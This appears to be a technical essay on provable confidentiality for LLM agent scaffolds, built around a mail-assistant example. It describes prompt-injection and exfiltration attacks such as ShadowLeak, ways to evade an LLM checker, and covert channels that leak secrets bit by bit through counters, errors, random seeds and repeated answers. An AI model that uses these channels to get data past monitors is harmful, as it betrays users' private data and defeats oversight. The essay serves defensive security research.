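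The attacker in this example never reads the inbox. Their email supplies a rule for transforming data they can't see. Kanniwadi and Myers call this mauling. In their own example, a sealed-bid auction, Bob sets his bid to Alice's bid plus one without knowing what she bid. Nonmalleable information flow rules this out by requiring that an attacker who can maul data gain nothing over one who can only supply their own values.

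This suits the mail assistant better than robust declassification, which in Kanniwadi and Myers's version also forbids an attacker from changing trusted outputs. People who send email have to be able to influence the booking, because the colleague proposes a day by email. A sender should be able to get Friday by writing "Friday", but shouldn't be able to get a day that depends on somebody else's message.

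Kanniwadi and Myers used the proof checker Rocq to prove that a type system can enforce these properties in a small programming language. If a program passes the type check, a powerful attacker can achieve only what a much weaker one could by acting at the explicit statements that release data or mark it as trusted. This supports the common practice of auditing those statements first. But a language model is not a program in this language, and its answer may depend on everything in the inbox if the whole inbox is in its prompt.

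The scaffold can solve this by limiting what the model reads. It could select the colleague's message by a fixed rule, such as matching the verified sender, and pass only that message to a fresh model call. A hostile email elsewhere in the inbox would then have no effect on the day. If an attacker controlled the colleague's account, they would learn only a function of text they had written.

A stricter option is to cancel any release that depends on untrusted input. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) uses this in a password checker to stop an attacker from finding the password by repeated guessing. When the guess is untrusted, the checker's result cannot affect the rest of the program. This would be too strict for the mail assistant, because almost all email is untrusted.

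### A fixed set of answers

The simplest release point is a fixed function with only a few possible outputs. If it has *k* possible outputs, it divides the possible secrets into at most *k* groups, and an observer learns only which group the secret is in. One output therefore carries at most log₂ *k* bits. Sabelfeld and Sands describe counting these groups as one way to measure what a program leaks.

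With *n* answers there are at most *kⁿ* possible sequences, so together they carry at most

log₂(*kⁿ*) = *n* log₂ *k* bits.

This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry up to 20 bits, enough to distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. There are 1,000,000 six-digit login codes, so twenty well-chosen questions can reveal any of them.

CHECK has eight possible outcomes, including holding the draft back, which WEB can also notice. Each use therefore carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Seven uses allow 8⁷ = 2,097,152 sequences, again more than enough for the code, so the 3-bit limit is useful only if the number of uses is also limited. The 3-bit limit covers only the answers themselves, so an observer who can time them may learn more.

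The bound is a worst case, and the actual leak depends on who chooses the questions. Asking whether the code is above 500,000 halves the possibilities, while asking whether it is 123456 usually eliminates only one. Sabelfeld and Sands note that equality tests can in principle reveal an entire secret, but much more slowly. Even a single bit can be sensitive, such as whether the user has a certain illness.

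*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* applies the idea of narrow outputs to agents. A model may propose a value, but trusted code must put it into a standard form, validate it and issue a release for one field at the destination. Suitable values include a time interval, a file path or an item from a short list. The amount of information these can carry varies widely. If a project has 4,096 files, naming one of them can carry 12 bits, four times as much as one use of CHECK.

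The information that free text can leak is far harder to bound. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) asked models to write stories without revealing a secret word. With "violin" as the secret, one model avoided the word but described a slender stringed instrument. A guesser choosing between two options was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Longer jokes also leaked the secret, but with short jokes the guesser's accuracy was very close to chance. These models were trying to keep the secret, whereas a model under an attacker's control would try to encode it.

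*MNC* (2026) proposes a protocol for sending only the necessary facts between agents, but notes that a check on one message may not control whether someone later forwards, logs or stores it.

### A person's approval

A person can decide cases that no fixed list anticipates, such as whether to tell the restaurant about the user's allergy. This works only if the approval applies to exactly what the person saw.

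In *Agent libOS*, Yingqi Zhang (2026) describes a scaffold in which an approval to release sensitive data covers one message, one recipient and particular versions of the source data. Sending the message uses up the approval. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless draft and then send a different one. The approval also doesn't make untrusted data trusted, so an operation that requires trusted input will still reject a stranger's text. Zhang doesn't claim that the scaffold controls what the recipient does with the message.

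The weak point is the reviewer's attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and their users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. In a small study of consent prompts, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully.

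A user who approves an uninformative prompt is approving something they haven't inspected, like a release point that passes an unopened attachment. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it approves whatever the script contains. The conventional approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows neither the details of the action nor what the agent did before. Without that history, even a careful reviewer could approve seven restaurant bookings without noticing that together they spell out a login code.

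### A second language model

A second model can review every message without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, and it can recognise paraphrases that a fixed rule would miss. In September 2026, Shim, Karim and colleagues tested such a system, FlowSeal, in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*.

Someone first registers the sensitive records and their owners. Ordinary code then intercepts the agent's tool calls and tracks which records may have influenced the agent. If the agent tries to write to a recipient the owner has neither approved nor blocked, a separate model call compares the relevant records with the proposed text. This call receives none of the agent's conversation and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED.

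This checker is stricter than CHECK. It is supposed to return SAFE only if the text reveals nothing from the protected records. If the colleague's email were such a record, the checker would have to block "Thursday". Deliberate disclosure requires a separate request for the owner's consent.

The attacks don't use prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues exclude from their threat model. In the running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. She can invite the agent to fill in its section of a shared document. She can give it a list of true and false diagnoses and ask it to delete the errors, which leaves the true ones. Or she can ask for the details on a shared page and request only the one-word reply "completed" by email.

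Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each. For one of the defences they compared, they gave the agent a detailed prompt with instructions to verify identities and obtain consent.

| Attack | Items leaked with the detailed prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request split across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

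Across all the attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. But when the owner was willing to share, only 32.7% of disclosures went through, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

These are good results against people who manipulate an agent through ordinary requests, but they don't show how the checker would handle text written to deceive it. The checker is isolated from the conversation, but it still reads the proposed output, which an attacker may have shaped. The paper also suggests an attack that splits one fact across several writes, each of which looks harmless alone.

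The verdicts can leak information too. If Emily can see whether a write succeeded, she learns one yes-or-no fact about the records from each verdict. She could ask the agent to post possible diagnoses one at a time and note which ones it fails to post.

### What the proof establishes if the checker errs

Shim and colleagues also prove a confidentiality theorem, under which no run of the agent can write content derived from a protected record to an outside destination unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. Their tests of FlowSeal with parts disabled or fixed help show how much depends on that exception. The leakage figures are for the shared-document attack.

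| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The theorem also holds for the version whose checker always answers SAFE, because every leak through the checker falls under the exception. Yet that version leaked almost as much as the one with no interception. The theorem therefore establishes only that protected data has to pass the checker. It doesn't bound how often the checker is wrong or how much damage an error does, and one mistaken SAFE can release a complete medical record. In the full system, leakage under the shared-document attack stayed below 2% with each of three models running the agent. That result applies to the attacks that Shim and colleagues tried, and the proof doesn't extend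 it to new ones.

The version that always answers BLOCKED can't make the mistake named in the theorem, so it should leak nothing. It leaked 1.3%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The model that scored the runs may have miscounted, or data may have left by a path the theorem doesn't describe. The result differs from the complete system's by only a few runs, too few to show that blocking everything is less safe.

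There are at least two such paths. First, the theorem protects only registered records, and in one test FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered. Second, the published algorithm checks only tools that the developer has listed as writing or sharing. It runs reading tools immediately and scans what they return, and it lets through any tool that isn't on a list. In the ShadowLeak attack, the agent sent out private data in the address of a web page it opened. A developer could easily classify the tool that opens pages as a reading tool, and the address would then go out unchecked.

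The mail assistant would be safer if a model proposed the day and ordinary code decided whether to release it. The code would accept only the seven days of the week and allow one release per booking. Even if the model made a mistake or followed a hostile instruction, the answer could reveal at most three bits, however much private mail the model had read.

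## When a more detailed design keeps the policy

A working mail assistant needs queues, locks, counters and error codes that the two-slot design lacks, and any of them could carry information from MAIL to WEB. Engineers could check the unwinding conditions for every step of the finished code, but it takes much less effort to prove the policy for the design and transfer the result to the code. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues found in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (2012) that, for the seL4 operating-system kernel, reasoning about the specification took roughly a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the code. The transfer works only if refinement preserves the policy, which ordinary refinement does not guarantee.

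### What ordinary refinement preserves

In its simplest form, refinement is inclusion. Let a behaviour be one complete run, together with everything observable in it. A system C refines a system A if

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A).

A specification usually leaves some choices open, and the implementation settles them. If the specification lets CHECK review waiting drafts in any order, the code can always take the oldest, which removes some behaviours and adds none.

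Refinement preserves any rule that each run satisfies or breaks independently of other runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a rule a trace property. One example forbids a system from writing to the network after it has read a file. If no run of A breaks this rule, no run of C can, because every run of C is also a run of A. The same argument applies to all safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens.

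Noninterference compares runs. Whether WEB may observe "Thursday" in one run depends on what WEB can observe in another run where MAIL did something else. When an implementation settles a choice that the design left open, it may remove the other run that made the first one harmless.

### One secret bit

The smallest example has a secret bit *h* and a public bit *p*. The specification allows *p* to become 0 or 1, whatever *h* is. The implementation copies *h* into *p*.

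| | Possible results if *h* = 0 | Possible results if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | *p* = 0 or *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 or *p* = 1 |
| Implementation | *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 |

The implementation refines the specification because it has only two of the specification's four behaviours. Someone who sees *p* = 0 learns nothing about *h* under the specification, since either value of *h* could have led to it, but learns the value of *h* under the implementation.

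Morgan, in *The Shadow Knows* (2006), uses nearly the same example and calls it the refinement paradox. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob with showing the same problem in 1989, namely that a correct refinement can lose the secrecy of its specification.

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, think "paradox" may be too strong a word. Refinement constrains what a system outputs, whereas confidentiality constrains how the system arrives at the output, so one shouldn't be expected to guarantee the other. But they also show how a malicious developer could exploit the gap. In their example, a login system can list its user accounts, and the specification doesn't fix the order. The developer's version sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a guess, and in descending order otherwise.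 By changing the guess and asking for the list again, the developer can quickly work out the password. Every list meets the specification, so the refinement proof still succeeds. A tool that may return search results in any order would give an agent's developer the same opportunity.

The problem comes from reading "0 or 1" as permission to choose by any method. If the specification instead requires *p* to become 0 or 1 with equal probability, copying *h* is no longer a refinement. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) points this out for a form of refinement that accounts for probabilities.

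### "The model may output anything"

A designer can't specify exactly what a language model will write, so they might specify that it can output any text. This works well for safety properties, because a scaffold that refuses a forbidden tool call whatever the model writes will also refuse it for any particular model's output.

For confidentiality, it repeats the mistake with the secret bit. Suppose the specification says that the model in WEB may request any web address. The possible requests are the same whatever the inbox contains, so the specification appears to reveal nothing about the inbox. Suppose also that a bug in the scaffold copies the inbox into WEB's prompt, and the model puts a line of it into an address. The specification allows any address, so the faulty scaffold still refines it. The agent in the ShadowLeak attack, which sent out personal data in this way, would also count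 as a correct implementation.

The mail assistant's design avoids this by treating each output of the model as a separate action. The actions *thursday* and *friday* both belong to MAIL, and each has only one possible result. The scaffold's developers must ensure that the model choosing WEB's actions has only WEB's data in its prompt. A bug that put the inbox in that prompt would create a flow from MAIL to WEB, which the proof could expose if the design counts the prompt as part of what WEB observes.

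### Security definitions that survive every refinement

Murray and colleagues chose a definition of security that refinement preserves. They adapted Rushby's unwinding conditions to machines in which an action may have several possible results. Local respect must hold for every possible result. Step consistency requires that if two states look alike to the domains concerned, every result of an action from one state must look the same to *u* as every result of that action from the other.

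A refinement can only remove results, so whatever holds for all of the specification's results also holds for those that remain. Therefore, if the specification satisfies the conditions, every refinement does too.

The drawback of step consistency is that no domain may see the outcome of an open choice. This follows from the case where the condition's two states are the same state. A state looks like itself to every domain, so any two results of one action from that state must look alike to every domain. The definition therefore rejects the specification that lets *p* be 0 or 1, before we consider the leaky implementation, because the public observer can see which value came out. It also rejects the specification "the model may output anything", even if the only domain that sees the output is the one running the model.

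Some security definitions tolerate visible choices. Generalized noninterference, for example, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the private inputs of the first and the public events of the second. A refinement can break this requirement by keeping the first two runs and dropping the third. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those policies that still hold after any set of runs is removed from a secure system. One such policy requires the system to look deterministic to public observers.

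In practice, the restriction requires more detailed specifications. Murray and colleagues could not prove confidentiality for a few functions in the seL4 specification because it left open decisions that might depend on confidential data. They had to specify how the kernel makes those decisions before they could continue.

*A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) takes this route for a computer that labels every piece of data. It proves noninterference for an abstract machine with the label rules built in, then proves that a lower-level machine refines the abstract one. The lower-level machine looks the rules up in a cache and calls a software handler when a rule is missing. Because the abstract machine is deterministic, noninterference carries over. The model has a single thread and no way to release secret data, but an agent scaffold usually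 needs several sub-agents running at once and a release point.

Morgan changed the refinement relation instead of the security definition. He tracks the "shadow" of *h*, the set of values *h* might still have given what an observer has seen. The shadow is {0, 1} after "*p* may become 0 or 1", but it contains only the true value after the program copies *h* into *p*. Under Morgan's relation, an implementation can't reveal more than its specification, so the copy isn't a valid refinement. His observer also remembers earlier values, so a program that copies *h* into *p* and then resets *p* to zero has still revealed *h*.

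Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, applies the idea to a public flight-tracking service, where planes that fly around a secret location reveal it. The idea is attractive for agents because a specification could keep "the model may output anything" with the understanding that the choice reveals nothing private. Someone would still have to prove that the real model's output is independent of the private data, and the only practical way to do so is to keep that data out of its prompt.

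### A message queue with two leaks

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for systems that have both a release point and several parts running at the same time. Its main example has three threads, each with a queue for incoming messages. If we call them WEB, MAIL and CHECK, the policy allows WEB to send to MAIL, MAIL to CHECK and CHECK to WEB. The mail assistant's policy also allows these three flows, and both policies forbid MAIL from sending to WEB.

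The specification has two operations, each of which happens in a single step:

- *send* checks the policy and adds a message to the recipient's queue if there is room;
- *receive* takes a message from the caller's own queue.

In the implementation, *send* takes several steps. It checks the policy, locks the queue so that no other thread can use it, adds the message and unlocks the queue. Sun and colleagues also give a faulty version with two extra features that a programmer might well think helpful.

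The faulty version keeps a counter of attempts to send to each thread. It raises the counter before checking the policy, and lowers it if the policy forbids the message. Suppose a hostile email has taken over MAIL, which keeps trying to send to WEB. Every attempt fails, but WEB is running at the same time and can see its counter go up and down. MAIL can reveal a digit of a login code by making that many attempts.

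The faulty version also tells the sender when a queue is full. WEB is allowed to send to MAIL, so it can fill MAIL's queue and then try to send one more message. That message goes through if MAIL has read something in the meantime and returns an error otherwise. MAIL can therefore send WEB one bit per round by choosing whether to read a message.

The faulty version passes an ordinary refinement proof. The usual proof relates an implementation state to a specification state if their queues hold the same messages, and it leaves out locks, counters and error codes. Each implementation step must then correspond to zero or more specification steps. Raising or lowering the counter corresponds to zero steps. A *send* that returns "queue full" leaves the messages unchanged, as does the specification's *send* when there is no room. The proof succeeds because the relation leaves out the parts of the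 state that leak information.

### Six conditions

Sun and colleagues' method, an unwinding-preserving simulation, consists of a state relation and a step mapping. The state relation relates states of the implementation to the corresponding states of the specification. The step mapping maps each implementation step to the specification action it carries out, or treats the step as silent if it carries out none.

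In the conditions below, s is a state of the implementation and σ is a state of the specification.

- **Start.** The two start states are related.
- **Silent steps.** If s is related to σ and a silent step leads from s to s′, then s′ is also related to σ.
- **Matched steps.** If s is related to σ and a step matched with action *a* leads from s to s′, then the specification can perform *a* from σ and reach a state related to s′.
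- **Same domain.** A matched step and its action in the specification belong to the same domain.
- **Policy.** The implementation's policy permits every flow that the specification's policy permits.
- **Same views.** If s₁ is related to σ₁ and s₂ to σ₂, then s₁ and s₂ look alike to a domain exactly when σ₁ and σ₂ look alike to it.

Sun and colleagues proved that if all six hold and the specification satisfies the unwinding conditions, the implementation also satisfies them and is therefore TA-secure. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle.

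When a silent step goes from s to s′, both states are related to the same σ, and σ looks like itself to every domain. By the same-views condition, s and s′ also look alike to every domain, so even the domain that performs the step cannot see it.

When a domain that may not send to *u* takes a matched step from s to s′, the specification performs the matching action, which belongs to the same domain, and moves from σ to σ′. Because the specification satisfies local respect, σ and σ′ look alike to *u*. The same-views condition then implies that s and s′ also look alike to *u*, so the implementation satisfies local respect.

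The proof of step consistency starts with two implementation states that look alike to *u*, and also to the acting domain if that domain may send to *u*. By the same-views condition, the related specification states look alike to the same domains. The specification is step consistent, so its states still look alike to *u* after the action, and by the same-views condition so do the resulting implementation states. This argument uses the condition in both directions, which is why the condition is stated with "exactly when".

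If the two systems have the same policy, as they do in Sun and colleagues' case studies, the policy condition holds automatically. If the policies differ, the implementation's policy must allow every flow that the specification's allows. This follows from local respect, which requires a proof that a step is invisible to *u* whenever the implementation's policy forbids the flow. The proof can get this from the specification only if the specification's policy forbids the flow too. The formula in the paper appears to have this direction, although the accompanying text describes the implementation's policy as the stricter one. Allowing a stricter policy would be unsound, because if the specification allowed MAIL to send to WEB, MAIL could do so openly, and an implementation that copied this behavior would violate a policy forbidding that flow.

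The six conditions also assume that both systems have the same domains. Van der Meyden studies refinements that split one domain into several, for example when a sub-agent starts its own sub-agents.

### The queue again

The counter now causes the proof to fail, however the engineer maps the steps. If raising the counter is a silent step, WEB must not be able to see it, but it can. If the engineer matches it with an action of the specification, that action must belong to MAIL. MAIL isn't allowed to send to WEB, so in a secure specification WEB can't see any of MAIL's actions. The same-views condition then requires that WEB can't see the counter rise, but it can. Lowering the counter afterwards doesn't help, because the conditions apply to each step separately.

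The "queue full" error violates the same-views condition. If two states differ only in whether MAIL's queue is full, WEB can tell them apart in the faulty implementation by trying to send. In the specification, WEB's view includes only its own queue, so it is the same in the two related states. An engineer could repair the mismatch by adding whether MAIL's queue is full to WEB's view in the specification. But then MAIL would change WEB's view whenever it read a message, and the specification itself would fail local respect.

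The secure version removes both features. It has no counter that other threads can see, and if a queue is full, it discards the message without notifying the sender. This is a drawback for an agent, because WEB can't determine whether to resend the message. Where a reply is essential, MAIL could send an acknowledgement through CHECK, which the policy permits.

The proof for the secure version must handle the time when the message is already in the queue but no other thread can see it. Sun and colleagues add a variable to the implementation that exists only for the proof. It records what the queue contained when it was last unlocked, and the proof treats this recorded queue as what a thread sees. The state relation requires the recorded queue to equal the specification's queue, and also to equal the actual queue when the actual queue is unlocked.

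The table follows CHECK as it sends "Thursday" to WEB, whose queue is empty at the start.

| Step by CHECK | Actual queue | Recorded queue | Specification's queue | Step mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check the policy | empty | empty | empty | silent |
| lock the queue | empty | empty | empty | silent |
| add the message | Thursday | empty | empty | silent |
| unlock the queue | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | *send* |

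The recorded queue and the specification's queue agree in every row. Both change at the step where CHECK unlocks the queue, which is the only step matched with *send*. If the policy forbids a message, *send* stops after the first row and every step is silent.

When several threads are running, other threads may act between any two rows of the table. Sun and colleagues avoid checking every possible interleaving by proving the simulation separately for each parallel part of the system. Each part guarantees that it changes a queue only while holding that queue's lock, and relies on the others to do the same. They then check that each part's guarantee implies what the others rely on. This approach would suit a scaffold with several sub-agents, because adding a sub-agent that gives the same guarantee needn't change the existing proofs.

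### Why earlier methods missed these leaks

Earlier refinement methods preserve security for sequential systems, in which only one thing happens at a time. They can treat a call to *send* as a single step and compare the states before and after it. This comparison is enough to find the "queue full" error, which researchers had reported in the single-core version of an avionics standard before Sun and colleagues found it in the multicore version. The counter has the same value before and after a forbidden call, so the comparison misses it. The counter is harmless in a sequential system because WEB can't run until the call has finished, but on two processor cores, WEB can observe the counter while it is raised.

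A later method, transparent trace refinement, does cover the steps inside a call. If an implementation step changes what is visible to some domain, the method requires a matching specification step that also changes it. This works when the policy isolates the domains completely, because a secure specification then has no such steps, so a correct implementation can't have any either.

Once the policy permits some flows, the specification contains such steps, and the method can match a forbidden step with a permitted one. Sun and colleagues' example carries over to the mail assistant. Suppose the policy check has a bug, and MAIL puts a message directly into WEB's queue. In the specification, CHECK may put the same message into the same queue. If the state relation ignores which thread is running, the two steps match, because both change WEB's view in the same way. The proof then succeeds even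 though the implementation bypasses the release point. The same-domain condition prevents this, because a step by MAIL can only match an action by MAIL.

The work that introduced transparent trace refinement handled intentional release by replacing the released data with harmless data in the system model, then proving complete isolation. Sun and colleagues object that someone then has to audit the replacements, and that it isn't clear what the result guarantees about the real system.

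### Effort and limits

Their second case study is a sealed-bid auction, which has a release point much like CHECK. Bidders may send to a server and the server may send to a publisher, but only the publisher may send to the bidders. The state relation also records that the published result can be the highest bid only after the auction has closed, and only if that bid exceeds the reserve price. The proof therefore limits what is released and when, as well as the route, which the policy fixes.

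The auction example took three weeks. The implementation has 202 lines, and the simulation proof has 620. The parts specific to security, which check that the relation preserves each domain's view and that matched steps belong to the same domain, took another 46 lines. For a team already planning to prove ordinary refinement, the security result takes little extra work, at least for programs like these, in which a lock makes it obvious which step should match the specification's action.

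The model leaves out time, so a domain sees parts of the state but not how long anything takes. The scheduler may pick any runnable thread, and Sun and colleagues assume that no secret influences its choice. In a real scaffold, WEB has to wait to send to MAIL while MAIL's queue is locked, and it can measure the wait. A version of *receive* that held the lock longer for some messages than for others could satisfy all six conditions and still leak information about MAIL's messages to WEB.

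Sun and colleagues also keep the ban on visible open choices, and they acknowledge that it excludes some harmless systems. A program that prints true or false at random without reading any secret reveals nothing, but it fails their conditions because two runs from the same state can look different, and because a program that prints the secret would be an ordinary refinement of it. A specification in which a scaffold samples a model's answer and shows it to some domain fails for the same reasons, even if the prompt contains nothing private.

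## Proofs about systems that contain a random model

A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, but the machines in most of the definitions so far have only one next state for each state and action. The refinement methods that allow several next states still exclude any scaffold that shows a sampled answer to a domain.

The randomness enters when the model picks a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator. The token is added to the prompt and the process repeats. In an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent that, given the same message, might check the customer's account in one run and recommend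 passing the message to a human in another.

### Three ways to represent a model call

Let *c* be the model's context, meaning everything in its prompt when the scaffold calls it. A specification can describe the call in three ways:

- as a nondeterministic choice, in which the model may return any text from some set and the specification doesn't say how it chooses;
- as a probability distribution, in which the model returns the text *y* with probability P(*y* | *c*);
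- as a function F(*c*, *r*), where *r* is a separate random input that stands for all the decoder's draws.

The distribution and the function can describe the same call. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a call is a sample from a distribution until somebody fixes the state of the random number generator. It is then a deterministic function, provided the model, context, decoding procedure and numerical environment also stay the same.

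*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a result of this kind for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The paper represents the model by an oracle, an imaginary table that lists the model's answer to every possible conversation at every call. Drawing the whole table at random and then running a deterministic interpreter gives each result the same probability as sampling the model's answers during the run.

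The three representations make different assumptions:

| Representation | About seeds | About state shared between calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic choice | none | the set includes every answer that such state could cause |
| Distribution | each call makes a fresh, independent draw | other calls don't change the probabilities |
| Function | private data doesn't influence *r*, and domains don't share random inputs | anything else that affects the answer is part of *c* or *r* |

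### Possible histories

Engelhardt and colleagues use nondeterministic choice. Their basic definition extends TA-security by requiring that *u* have the same set of possible histories after α as after β whenever ta(α, *u*) = ta(β, *u*). A history contains everything *u* has done and observed, whereas the deterministic definitions compare only what *u* observes at the end.

The two comparisons are equivalent for deterministic machines, but an example from Engelhardt and colleagues shows that they are not equivalent for nondeterministic ones. Applied to the mail assistant, the example has WEB observe 0 at the start and then act twice, and MAIL may have acted beforehand.

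| | After WEB's first action | After its second action | Possible histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL has not acted | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0, 1, 2 or 0, 2, 1 |
| MAIL has acted | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0, 1, 1 or 0, 2, 2 |

At each moment, WEB's possible observations are the same in both rows. But WEB can store the first number and check whether it changes, which reveals whether MAIL acted. A scaffold would leak this way if it alternated between two request numbers but stopped alternating once MAIL had run.

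Random choices also separate two readings of a policy that are equivalent in deterministic machines: that WEB cannot deduce anything about MAIL, and that MAIL cannot affect WEB. Suppose a scaffold draws a hidden random bit, MAIL can flip it, and WEB then sees it. WEB may see 0 or 1 whether or not MAIL flipped the bit, so it can't deduce what MAIL did. But once the bit has been drawn, MAIL's action determines what WEB sees. Engelhardt and colleagues rule out such systems by requiring persistence, which means that the definition must hold from every reachable state, not only from the start state.

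This matters in practice if MAIL can see the bit. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, discuss a program that shows a private user a random bit *x*, reads a bit *y* from that user and publishes *x* ⊕ *y*, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. To send a secret bit *z*, the user enters *y* = *x* ⊕ *z*, and the program publishes

*x* ⊕ (*x* ⊕ *z*) = *z*.

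An observer who doesn't know *x* can't work out *y* but can read *z* directly. An attacker who controlled MAIL could do the same with any random value that the scaffold showed MAIL and later mixed into public output.

### Sub-agents with a common outside contact

In another of Engelhardt and colleagues' machines, the policy forbids all flows between three domains, H, L1 and L2. H may or may not act, and then L1 and L2 each act once and observe one bit.

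| | L1 sees | L2 sees | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H has not acted | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| H has acted | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

Neither L1 nor L2 alone can learn anything about H. Together they can tell whether H has acted by comparing their bits, which match if and only if it has not.

Suppose two sub-agents each send a request to a different website, and a third reads the user's medical files. The scaffold puts a random session number in each web request. It normally uses the same number for both, but draws a new one if the medical sub-agent has run between the two requests. Each site receives only a random number, but a company that owns both sites can compare the numbers and find out whether the agent read the medical files.

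No policy inside the scaffold can stop the two sites from sharing information with each other. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore require that a group's combined histories reveal no more than the combined information its members were permitted to have. They distinguish groups that pool their information after the run from groups that share it at every step, as two sites with one owner could. Groups that share at every step also learn the order of their own actions. Each kind of group has its own requirement, and neither requirement implies the other.

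In deterministic machines, colluding domains that combine their histories get no information beyond their combined permissions, because each domain's history depends only on information the policy permitted it to receive. All of Engelhardt and colleagues' definitions therefore reduce to TA-security on these machines.

To prove security against groups, they strengthen the unwinding conditions. If two states look alike to every member of a group and to the acting domain, then for each result of an action from one state, the other state must have a result that looks the same to the whole group at once. The machine with L1 and L2 fails this condition. By local respect, the states with and without H's action must look alike to both L1 and L2. If L1 acts and sees 0 in each case, then L2 must see 0 in one case and 1 in the other when it acts, so no result matches. The stronger conditions imply all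 of their definitions of security, but some secure systems fail them.

Having several release points creates a similar problem. *Intransitive Non-Interference for Cryptographic Purposes* notes that two pieces of data can together reveal all of a secret even if neither carries any information about it alone. MAIL could send a random bit *r* through one release check and *r* ⊕ *s* through another, where *s* is the secret. Each bit alone would look random. Under one of the paper's definitions, any group of intermediaries that covers every route from sender to receiver must be able to block the flow, whatever the other intermediaries do. A scaffold with two release checks would need to coordinate them or use a single check that covers everything that leaves.

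### Equal possibilities, unequal probabilities

Nondeterministic choice records which answers can occur but not how often. Suppose WEB's model sends "approve" or "reject" to an outside site, and a bug in the scaffold has put private mail in its prompt. The model approves with probability 0.5 if the mail contains secret A and 0.6 if it contains secret B. Both answers are possible under both secrets, so there is no leak under a definition based on possible outputs.

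If A and B were equally likely beforehand, one "approve" raises the probability of B to 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%. An attacker who can repeat the request does much better. The best strategy is to guess B if more than about 55% of the answers are approvals. If the answers are independent, the attacker's chance of being right is:

| Answers seen | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
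| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Probabilistic noninterference rules this out by comparing probabilities. Whenever two situations differ only in ways the policy hides from the observer, every history *v* must satisfy

P(*v* | secret A) = P(*v* | secret B).

Gray (1992) gave an early definition of probabilistic noninterference. O'Neill and colleagues extended it to interactive programs, requiring each sequence of public events to have the same probability whatever strategy a private user follows. In *Probabilistic Noninterference*, Popescu and Hölzl (2014) used the proof assistant Isabelle to formalise versions for multithreaded programs.

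A test that checks only which outputs are possible is almost useless for a language model. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any text can follow any prompt unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens.

Equal probabilities are the right requirement, but testing can't establish them. If 400 answers are used to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from 0.6, distinguishing 0.5 from 0.501 equally reliably would take about four million, and a real model has far more than two possible outputs. The practical solution is again to keep the secret out of the context, because if the context *c* is the same under both secrets, P(*y* | *c*) is too.

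### Shared seeds and shared servers

This argument assumes that nothing except *c* and *r* affects the answer, and that private data doesn't affect *r*. A shared random number generator can break the second assumption. In an example adapted from O'Neill and colleagues, MAIL and WEB take bits from one list that starts 1, 0. MAIL takes a bit only if its secret is 0, and WEB then publishes the next bit. WEB publishes 0 if the secret is 0, because MAIL has already taken the 1, and publishes 1 if the secret is 1, so anyone who knows the list can work out the secret from the published bit.

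O'Neill and colleagues therefore use a separate list for each level of secrecy. If two sampled models shared one seeded generator, the length of MAIL's answer would change which random numbers WEB draws afterward, so each domain needs its own generator with an unrelated seed.

A commercial model may answer identical requests differently even with a fixed seed. OpenAI warns that outputs may differ slightly even when users set a seed, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). One cause is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The AI company Thinking Machines explains in a post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The order matters because computers round, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The answer can therefore vary with the load on the server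 even if the decoder always takes the most probable token.

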